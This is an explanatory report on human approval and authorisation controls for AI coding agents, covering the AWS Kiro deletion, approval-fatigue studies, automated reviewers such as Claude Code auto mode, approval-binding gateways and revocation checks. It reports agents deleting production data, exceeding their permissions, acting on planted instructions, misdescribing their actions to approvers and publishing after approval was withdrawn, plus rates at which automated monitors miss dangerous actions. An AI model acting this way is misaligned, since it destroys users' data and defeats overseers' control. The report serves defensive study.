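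TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon disputed other parts of the newspaper's report in detail, so its silence on the deletion makes the newspaper's account of it more likely, although that account relies on anonymous sources.

Amazon's argument about the role is fair. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. If the engineer's role had not included permission to delete that environment, AWS would have refused the request, whether a person or a program sent it.

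### How the agent came to have the engineer's permissions

The Decoder reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. This takes no special decision. AWS explains on its security blog that a coding assistant on a developer's computer takes its credentials from that computer, and that the developer chooses which ones it uses. Without further controls, developers often choose their own administrator credentials or even a production role. A deletion then needs only a few steps:

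1. The engineer signs in, and AWS issues credentials for the role to the engineer's computer.
2. The engineer gives the agent a task.
3. The agent writes a command that deletes something and runs it with those credentials.
4. AWS checks whether the role may delete that thing, and if so, deletes it.

User-context authorisation doesn't stop an engineer from changing production through the agent without a second reviewer, because the engineer is authorised to make the change. The agent isn't a confused deputy either, since it can do no more than the engineer can. The engineer has too much power, and only their own judgement limits how they use it.

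AWS describes human judgement as the safeguard behind broad human permissions. A developer's administrator role may cover every operation on stored files because the developer recognises production data and knows what to delete and when. An agent with the same role lacks that understanding and can make thousands of requests in seconds. Amazon said any tool could have caused the interruption, which is true of any tool with that role, but AWS's own security staff tell customers that giving such a role to an agent adds a risk. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this concerns how often mistakes happen, not how much damage each one does.

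AWS recommends giving agents a separate role with fewer permissions. Since a developer can ignore that advice, it also recommends a permission boundary, a limit that the security team attaches to a role. The role can then use only the permissions that both its own policy and the boundary allow. AWS also marks requests that agents make through the connecting servers it runs for them, so that a company can apply different rules to agents and developers. The company could, for example, let engineers delete an environment but refuse the same request from an agent. But if the agent runs a command in a terminal instead, the request carries no mark and looks as though the engineer had typed it.

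### Why a request for authorisation is not a second review

In CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS said that users decide which actions Kiro can take and that by default it "requests authorization before taking any action". Even if Kiro did ask in December, it would have asked the engineer who had given it the task. As in ServiceNow's supervised mode, the requester would also have been the approver, so the only person reviewing the action would have already decided that the task was a good idea.

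The user can also turn the prompts off. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* describes three choices, Yes, Trust and No. Trust lets the agent use that tool for the rest of the session without asking. Users can keep a list of trusted commands too, but according to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, the software checks only whether a command starts with a trusted pattern and does not analyse the rest. Kiro's *Security considerations* warns users not to trust all tools at once in production, and adds: "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro."

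These pages date from May to August 2026, so they don't establish how Kiro behaved in December 2025. They do show that "any action" is too broad for the current version. In the default mode, described in Kiro's *Autopilot*, the agent changes files without asking at each step but still needs approval for commands that the user has not trusted. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". This suggests that the engineers had switched the prompts off or were approving whatever appeared.

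TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. The survey found that 96 per cent of respondents did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project.

### How to enforce review by a second person

A second reviewer may still miss a bad change. The review is a breakpoint only if software enforces it, and a wrong setting in any of several places can undo that enforcement.

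**The role that proposes a change cannot execute it.** At the hypothetical retailer, the on-call engineer and her agent could write a change to the payments database's settings, but only the deployment system would have the role that applies it. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends giving an agent its own limited credential and preventing it from writing directly to the protected copy of the code that a company uses for releases. These controls fail if the engineer's everyday role can still change production, because the agent can use that role to bypass the deployment system. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all.

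**The requester and the approver must be different people.** The deployment system has to compare their authenticated identities and refuse the change if they match. If the retailer follows the advice to give its agent a separate identity, the engineer could pass this check while approving a change that her own agent proposed. The system should therefore count the agent's request as hers.

An administrator who controls the accounts can also defeat the comparison. AWS's multi-party approval service requires a team to approve certain operations. In February 2026, the service began emailing each approver a six-digit code, which the approver must enter within ten minutes for the vote to count (AWS, 2026). Without the code, an administrator of the sign-in system could reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's name. The code helps only if the administrator can't also read the approver's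 email.

**The deployment system blocks changes that nobody has approved.** In AWS's release software, a manual approval step halts the release, notifies the reviewers and records who decided. With multi-party approval, AWS also checks that the requester has permission for the operation, first before opening the approval request and again when the approval arrives. If the retailer withdrew the engineer's access in between, the change would not go ahead.

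But multi-party approval covers only a list of operations AWS has defined, so other operations need no vote. Any deployment system has the same gap if changes can reach production without passing through it. On 5 March 2026 Amazon's retail site lost 6.3 million orders in an outage, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised. The documents attributed the outage to a production change that somebody had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon had a process for these systems, but the deployment system evidently did not enforce it.

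**Emergency access leaves a record and expires.** A service can fail when no reviewer is available. Approvers also leave or stop responding, so AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends checking every 90 days that a team still replies. A company can keep an emergency role that lets one person act alone and alerts colleagues as soon as someone uses it. The role's credentials must expire automatically, because people forget to withdraw access after fixing the fault. AWS can issue credentials that expire after an hour.

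While somebody uses that role, there is no second reviewer, and a log can only show afterwards what happened. Automatic renewal is the easiest way to lose the control, because it makes an emergency role permanent. The retailer should also prevent the agent from using the role and store the log where the role can't delete it.

### Official advice on a second administrator

The US government recommended a second approver in March 2026, after an attack that involved no AI agent. On 11 March, attackers disrupted the Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American medical technology company. A week later, CISA (2026) urged organisations to strengthen their device-management systems, which let an administrator configure or wipe staff computers and phones from one place. It did so because attackers were misusing this legitimate software.

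CISA advises companies that use Intune, Microsoft's device-management product, to require a second administrative account to approve sensitive changes, such as wiping devices or changing scripts, configurations and administrators' own permissions. Including permissions matters because an attacker who could change them without that approval might first remove the approval rule.

The advice suits any sensitive tool, whether or not an agent operates it, because a single administrator's session is enough to do great damage. But the rule requires only a second account, so one person with two administrator accounts could approve their own change, as could a thief who had stolen both. CISA pairs the rule with phishing-resistant MFA and minimal permissions for each role, which make the second account harder to obtain.

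### What the new peer review rule implies about the cause

One of Amazon's new safeguards is mandatory peer review for production access. It remedies weak access controls whether a person or an agent makes the change, so it fits well with Amazon's claim that the interruption was simply user error. The Decoder's argument that the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with that claim is therefore only partly right.

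Amazon's remedy fits the words "user error" less well. If one engineer's role had been the whole problem, correcting the role would have been enough. The Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although AWS would normally require it. The remedy therefore addresses a gap in Amazon's own system that let one mistaken decision affect customers. It doesn't show whether the agent made that decision more likely.

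After the retail outages of March 2026, Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice from an outdated internal page, and that its systems had let the resulting user error spread further than it should have. Amazon came close there to conceding the point about its system, and the same description would fit the December incident.

Reports conflict on whether Amazon then tightened its approval rules for AI-assisted work. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an internal note that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the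 shop. According to NDTV's summary, for 90 days engineers had to get two people to review any change to about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial and the two-reviewer rule can both be true if the rule covered all engineers, whether or not they used an AI tool. Such a rule is also easier to enforce because the deployment system doesn't have to identify who or what wrote a change.

Reviews take staff time, and Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon's remedy needs the staff it has been laying off. Roytburg counts about 30,000 corporate jobs cut between October 2025 and January 2026. Neither source shows that the cuts included reviewers, but a team with too few reviewers has a strong reason to approve quickly or to use the emergency role.

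The phrase "peer review for production access" also does not specify what the peer reviews. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access to production, the engineer's agent can still delete an environment. To stop that, the colleague has to approve the deletion itself.

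## Experiments on what a human approval covers

A colleague asked to approve a deletion may do so without reading the request, read a description that leaves out what the deletion destroys, or withdraw the approval before the system acts on it. Researchers tested all three cases in 2026, some with people and others with language models or simulated approvers.

### How often people read the request

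In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs most commands. Users accept 93 per cent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents but 3 per cent of single requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high acceptance rate for single requests doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would accept most of them too.

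Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests, nearly all of them harmless. Each careless approval that turns out fine makes the next one easier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. According to the paper, these users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

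Anthropic measured attention directly in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, who were not told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences, so engineers managing their own production database would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automated reviewer.

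People did better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven actions. The prompts were in plain language. The study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire.

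### Whether fewer prompts help

The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. Yan's other two groups tested versions of this idea.

For one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the participant. Despite having fewer prompts to answer, these participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the overstepping actions, slightly less than people who answered all 18.

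The remaining group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved everything one by one. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 199 overstepping actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already done the checking. The groups had only 34 to 44 members each, and Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

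Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill simulated the same trade-off, with an approver who grows more likely to accept with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of sessions when the system never asked for approval and in 35 per cent when it asked about everything. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 per cent, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The fatigue rates were assumptions, but every prompt that a company removes does leave an action that nobody reviews, so it should remove prompts only where a mistake would do little harm. The hypothetical retailer could let its agent change staging without approval and require approval only for production, where there are few changes a day.

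Some users watch the agent instead of approving each step. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a study by Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they watch depends on perceived risk, trust in the agent, time and fatigue. Interrupting can stop a long task that drifts off course, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

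### An automated first reviewer

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions in the user's place. It became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later for every plan.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project's folder. For other actions, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because these can contain planted instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't tell where a value in a call came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked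 up the job's number or made it up.

A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one blocked. This two-step review wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The share of dangerous actions it lets through varies widely between tests. Anthropic tested it on real cases of overstepping, invented attempts to leak data and attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harsher outside test of an early version, using deliberately ambiguous requests about running servers.

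| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions let through | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 commands that paid testers also saw | 11% | Anthropic |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios | 81% | Machine Heart |

The 17 per cent comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic reports that in most of these misses the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to overwrite the shared history of the code.

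The 81 per cent is partly due to the exemption for edits inside the project. An edit to a program's code is easy to undo, but a project folder can also hold settings that the next release applies to live servers. Machine Heart reports that many risky changes went through as file edits, which the reviewer never saw.

In the tester study, tired people added almost nothing to the automated reviewer. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, so requiring both to approve would have cut the misses to 110. The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

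Automated review may still do better than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves. That advice makes sense only if reviews are rare enough for people to read what they are approving.

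OpenAI takes a similar approach in its coding agent, Codex, which normally works in a sandbox. OpenAI describes a feature called Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges any request to act outside the sandbox by the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI says that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99 per cent of the requests it reviews. Neither figure is an error rate, which can't be worked out without knowing how many of the requests were dangerous.

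In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. The reviewer therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Against recent Claude models, none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it, so this result shows little about the reviewer's effect.

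### Showing the approver the real effect

An attentive approver can still approve the wrong action if the request doesn't show what will happen. In 31 of the reports of damaged files, the prompt showed only a command. A one-line request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

One remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give an automated approver a short report of what changed, as the system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does. In two test tasks, the user had asked for a command that did more than they wanted, and Claude Code's auto mode had allowed it. One was a deployment tool that also overwrote source code. The other was a database update that also dropped three tables, which appeared in the report as the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. With the report, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent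 found a safe way to finish. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

People also decide better when they have more information, up to a point. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the raw invoice rows into that file.

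The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, each with a different kind of request.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values in the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

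In the invoice scenario, the last version states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer has to compare that with the instruction. Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The further gain from the combined statement is uncertain, since the range Hossain and colleagues calculate for it includes zero. The statement didn't help when a violation depended on several linked steps, and reviewers approved seven of 30 such actions with or without it.

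Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions. Half of the requests they saw were bad, so they had much more reason to look closely than a reviewer who sees one bad request a month.

### Who writes the description

The descriptions in that experiment came from a trusted record of what the agent had done, but many real approval requests contain the agent's own description. An agent that has followed planted instructions may misdescribe its action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill base their remedy on European payment rules, under which the code a customer enters must be tied to the amount and payee shown on the screen and stops being valid if either changes.

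They built a gateway, on a separate computer that the agent can't control, to apply the same rule to tool calls:

1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway.
2. The gateway writes the call in a standard form with every value included, and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any value changes.
3. The gateway builds the approval request from that form and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
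4. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs the digest.
5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent submits different values, the gateway refuses.

At the retailer, the payments team would see the real database and the new retention period, even if the agent had described the request as routine maintenance.

Attacks on approvals either mislead the approver or change or reuse the action after it is approved. The researchers simulated both kinds. When approvals named no particular action, the attacks that came after approval succeeded every time. They all failed against the gateway design, which has no general approval to misuse, so this result reflects the design more than anyone's vigilance.

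When the agent gave a false account of what it was doing, the number of attacks approved depended on what the approver saw. In 609 test cases, a simulated approver who compared the request with the user's task let 54 per cent of attacks through when the agent had written the description, and 3 per cent when the gateway had written it. That 3 per cent consisted entirely of actions that the policy allowed without approval. But a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen let 54 per cent through even when the gateway had written the description. Removing the explanation reduced that to 5 per cent. A company that shows approvers the gateway's description should therefore consider leaving out the agent's explanation.

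The researchers also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models refused 30 per cent of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98 per cent when they read the gateway's. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests with the gateway's description, compared with none with the agent's. Most of those refusals happened because the test emails contained placeholder text, which the models treated as suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. No people took part, so the experiment shows how much the information matters to an approver who reads it. The human reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study fell short of that standard.

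The phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the user's own computer, because no test compromised that display. The phone is useful when someone else controls the confirmation channel, as at ServiceNow, where the requester could answer the confirmation in the same chat.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill then examined ten toolkits for building and running agents. In eight of them, they could measure whether an approval stayed tied to the approved action. It did in three and partly did in a fourth, but in the other four something other than the approver could change what ran afterwards. They also tested whether seven of the toolkits limited how many approval requests an agent could raise in one run. None did, so a developer who wants to protect approvers from fatigue has to add that limit.

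### When the owner withdraws the approval

An approval can be out of date even if the approver paid attention and judged the request correctly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what happens when the owner withdraws an approval while the agent is still working.

The main experiment used OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, and two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library. A release service outside the agent's sandbox kept the approvals, one for production and another for staging. In the runs with a silent withdrawal, the sequence was:

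1. The agent fixes the bug, tests the code and prepares a version to publish.
2. It reads that the owner has approved publication to production.
3. The owner withdraws that approval, and nothing notifies the agent.
4. The agent asks the release service to publish to production.

In one version of the experiment, the service checked only whether the code and its destination were still as the agent expected. They were, because the owner had changed only the approval. In the protected version, the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication.

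Five models each did both tasks twice under four conditions, for a total of 80 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always reached the point of publishing. With only the resource check, all 12 of their withdrawn production changes went through. With the approval check, none did, and all 12 changes with a valid approval still succeeded. The two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, published in only two of their 32 runs, so they add little evidence.

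The 12 out of 12 is no surprise, because a service that never checks approvals will not refuse a request that lacks a valid one. The instructions told the agents how to check an approval's status, but in the protected runs none of the three stronger models did so before its first attempt to publish. After the refusal, they published to staging in 11 of 12 runs, as the instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. The code passed its tests in all of these models' runs, including the unauthorised ones, so a company that judged the agents only by their finished work would have counted them all as successes.

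### Why a notice to the agent is not enough

Telling the agent about the withdrawal helps, but how much depends on the model. In a separate study, the same five models carried out 18 tasks on small test services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval, and the facts it rested on, still held. The approval or those facts changed in 36 runs per model under each of three arrangements. The agent received no signal in the first, a notice in the second, and a tool for checking the current status in the third. The table shows how often the agent finished the task without authority.

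| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked many of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so well with the status tool because it used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models did so in half of their runs or fewer. Most of Qwen's failures in runs with a notice happened because it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

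LangChain, one of the toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited, can pause an agent until a person approves its tool call. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during that pause and then gave the approval. LangChain ran the call without checking again, and the model had no chance to react because it had no turn between the change and the execution. All 28 calls in this test ran without valid authority, but none did when a check was added at the tool.

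Developers have already had to fix failures like these. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent software OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something that the approval hadn't covered. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

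### A grant that expires and works once

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, CommitGate, is a program that sits in front of the system that makes the change and checks for one approval that meets every condition at that moment. The approval must still be in force and must name this exact change. The facts it was based on must still be true, any earlier steps must be complete, and the task must not have been cancelled.

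A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose the retailer's payments team approves a shorter retention period while the database's settings are at version 7. Somebody then changes the settings, which makes them version 8. A second manager approves the request for version 8 but withdraws that approval an hour later. In a system that checks the conditions separately, the request would pass both checks, because the first approval is still in force and the second is for the current version. CommitGate would refuse the request, because no approval still in force covers version 8.

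If one system holds both the approvals and the data, it can check the approval and make the change in a single operation. Often they are separate, and the owner can withdraw the approval in the moment between the answer from one system and the change in the other. Checking again just before the change makes that gap smaller without closing it. CommitGate closes it with a temporary grant, which Santos-Grueiro calls a reservation:

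1. The approval service confirms that the approval is still valid.
2. It issues a reservation for that exact change to that version of the data, with an expiry time and a number that can be used only once.
3. The system that holds the data checks the reservation, makes the change and records the number as used, all in one operation.

A reservation cannot be reused, applied to a different change or a newer version, or used after it expires. In tests where the owner withdrew the approval just after an earlier check had passed, the designs that relied on checks before the change let every request through, while the reservation design refused all 15 requests made to it. The reservation design also accepted every request that had a fresh valid approval.

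### What the check costs

CommitGate's selection of approvals added less than a millisecond on average to the path from request to change, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total.

The reservation's lifetime is a harder compromise. Once the approval service has issued a reservation, the owner can't stop it by withdrawing approval and has to wait for it to expire. A short lifetime limits this risk but causes valid changes to fail. When 16 requests were sent at once to different targets, 95.5 per cent finished within a 100-millisecond limit if each had its own client process. When all 16 shared a process on a desktop computer, the median delay before use was 342 milliseconds, and almost none finished in time. A one-second limit let nearly all of them through and would be short enough for most changes at the retailer.

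Tying an approval to an exact version also blocks some harmless changes. When 16 agents tried to change the same object at once, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version and the other 15 reservations were still tied to the old one. In the LangChain tests, changing a field unrelated to the request also invalidated the approval. A team whose agents often work on the same data would have to approve changes repeatedly, which brings back approval fatigue. The extra approvals add little work when there are only a few production changes a day.

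Santos-Grueiro proved with the proof checker Lean that a system built this way never makes a change without a valid approval, provided certain conditions hold. One is that no agent can bypass the protected system, as the agent at PocketOS could have done with the token it found. Another is that people have listed every fact an approval depends on. If the payments team agrees to delete old records because a backup exists, but nobody records that condition, the system will delete them even if somebody has since removed the backup.

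## Which controls organisations usually have and which they lack

In the table, a control is "absent" if the system did not have it, "outside the path" if it existed but the request took a route that avoided it, and "passed" if it ran and let the request through.

| Case | Sign-in checks | User-context authorisation | Parameter validation | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure rule | Worked for user accounts; outside the path for agent identities | Absent | Absent | Absent |
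| Instagram | Worked for owners who had turned on 2FA; absent for the rest | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ServiceNow | Outside the path | Passed | Absent | Passed |
| Railway | Outside the path | Passed | Passed | Outside the path |
| AWS | Passed | Passed | Absent | Outside the path |

The Azure row describes a rule, not an incident, so "absent" there means only that Microsoft's rule does not include the control. The AWS row is partly inference, since the reports describe no check on the values in Kiro's commands and only the Financial Times's anonymous sources say that AWS normally required a second approval.

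Four controls across four incidents give 16 cases. The control existed but did not stop the change in ten, was missing in five, and worked in one, for the Instagram owners who had turned on 2FA. An auditor who asked the four companies only whether they had sign-in checks, authorisation and approval would have been told yes ten times out of 12.

In every incident where authorisation ran, it allowed the request, because the identity was false at ServiceNow and the rights were too broad at Railway and AWS. Parameter validation was usually missing, and the only check that ran, at Railway, covered only the format of an identifier. These incidents became known because the change went through, so we can't tell from them how often the same controls succeed.

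### What the surveys measure

In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published in April 2026, 53 per cent of organisations reported that AI agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47 per cent reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security and governance software for AI, commissioned the survey. According to Claw Times, the sample was 445 IT and security professionals, and only 8 per cent said their agents had never gone beyond their intended scope. The remaining 39 per cent fit neither answer, perhaps because they could not tell.

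An agent can exceed its intended permissions only if its actual permissions are wider, as at AWS, or if it finds another credential, as at PocketOS. The 53 per cent figure is therefore indirect evidence that authorisation is often too loose. But "exceeded" could mean anything from reading an extra folder to deleting a database, and the sponsor benefits from a high number.

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 enterprise leaders for its 2026 report on AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization*, 73 per cent named data privacy and security as their top AI risk, but only 21 per cent had a mature governance model for autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, and a company can have a mature governance model without any check at the tool.

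These headline figures do not measure how many organisations require MFA, give each agent its own identity, pass the user's identity to tools, validate calls or require approval. The toolkit audits by Mellafe Zuvic and by Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill give more direct evidence on validation and approval, because a company that adds nothing has only what its supplier built. Both audits found toolkits that lacked these checks by default, though careful teams may have added them.

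In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these (55 per cent), an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker, so stronger sign-in checks would probably have made no difference. Agents deleted or wiped something in 65 cases, which Halamish and Tokarev blame mostly on coding agents that worked without confirmation steps.

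The count of 188 may be unreliable. Cyera sells products for controlling agents. Its researchers sorted the reports with prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and then reviewed the results by hand, but they give no error rate. Their three categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The examples include robotaxis that stranded passengers, which have little to do with office agents. Cyera also reports that PocketOS lost some data for good, although Railway had recovered the database about a month before Cyera published.

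The sample also favours visible damage. A deleted database soon becomes public, but a company can quietly fix a leaked password or an agent that gave itself extra rights. Halamish and Tokarev expect these quieter cases to be under-reported. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Since nobody knows how many agents were running, the figures can't show whether each agent became more dangerous.

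### Why the gaps fall where they do

Sign-in checks are common because they come with a company's identity service. The supplier writes the check once for every application, so a team that builds an agent doesn't have to do anything. The supplier can also make the check compulsory, as Microsoft has for changes to Azure resources. But an identity service covers only the sign-ins that go through it. It doesn't check requests that use a key from a file or come through a chat channel that links people by email address.

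*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) explains how an agent's actions can bypass other existing controls in the same way. In a staged demonstration by the security company Eve Security, a developer asked a coding agent to carry out a ticket, and the agent deleted a production table because an add-on it had loaded contained an instruction to do so. Code review could not catch this because it happens before code is added to a project, and the agent picked up the instruction while it was working. The database recognised only a service account, which looks the same whether a person, a script or a model is using it.

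Migdal points out that a developer's editor does not normally have standing write access to a production database, and an approval or change ticket is usually required. Connecting an agent to the database removes that separation, often without anyone deciding to. Eve Security has an interest in this argument, since Migdal's remedy is a security product between the agent and the database.

Organisations lose user-context authorisation when many users share one agent account. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an extension that should read only the current user's documents but connects with an account that can read everyone's. Shared accounts are less work for developers, who set up one connection to each system, whereas an agent that acts for its users needs a separate token for each user and each system.

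Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad administrator role to get a pilot working and never narrow it. Other teams start with read access and grant broad write access later, when they want the agent to fix the problems it finds.

Even a supplier's own design can fail to pass the user's identity to the tool. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns that if developers don't pass on the user's identity, every call runs with the agent's permissions. But the connections it describes from AWS's gateway to the tools use a role, an API key or a token issued to the application, and none of these identifies the user. The gateway therefore has to check whether the user is authorised, by reading the user's role from the token that arrived with the request. Anyone who can reach the tool without going through the gateway avoids that check.

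Software can authenticate every call without identifying the user behind it. In *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, Velida describes a hobby project, an assistant that answers questions about the developer's health data and attaches the same key to every request. This is harmless with one user, but in a company the key would identify the application but not the employee who made the request.

Suppliers can help least with parameter validation, because the right limits depend on what each tool is for. Velida's assistant has 12 tools, all read-only, and somebody had to write limits into each one. Tools that take a date range reject ranges longer than 365 days. Tools that return pages of records silently reduce requests for more than 50 records a page to 50.

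Silently correcting an invalid parameter is convenient when an agent is reading data but dangerous when it is making changes, so a rule for changes should refuse the call instead. If the hypothetical retailer's rule quietly raised the thief's one-day retention period to the 90-day minimum, the database would still delete nine months of records.

Velida has not built a central gate like the policy layer that AI Village prefers. The assistant's log records which tools the model called but not the values it used, so a reviewer could not tell from the log afterwards that a value was wrong.

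Rules also go out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write operation to a connector that can only read today, and recommends blocking new operations until their owner has reviewed them. Central policy languages reduce the work of maintaining rules. In an example from AWS, a rule lets clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients, and AWS software can draft such rules from ordinary language. People still have to check the drafts, because FAVA blocked many legitimate actions when it used rules written by a model.

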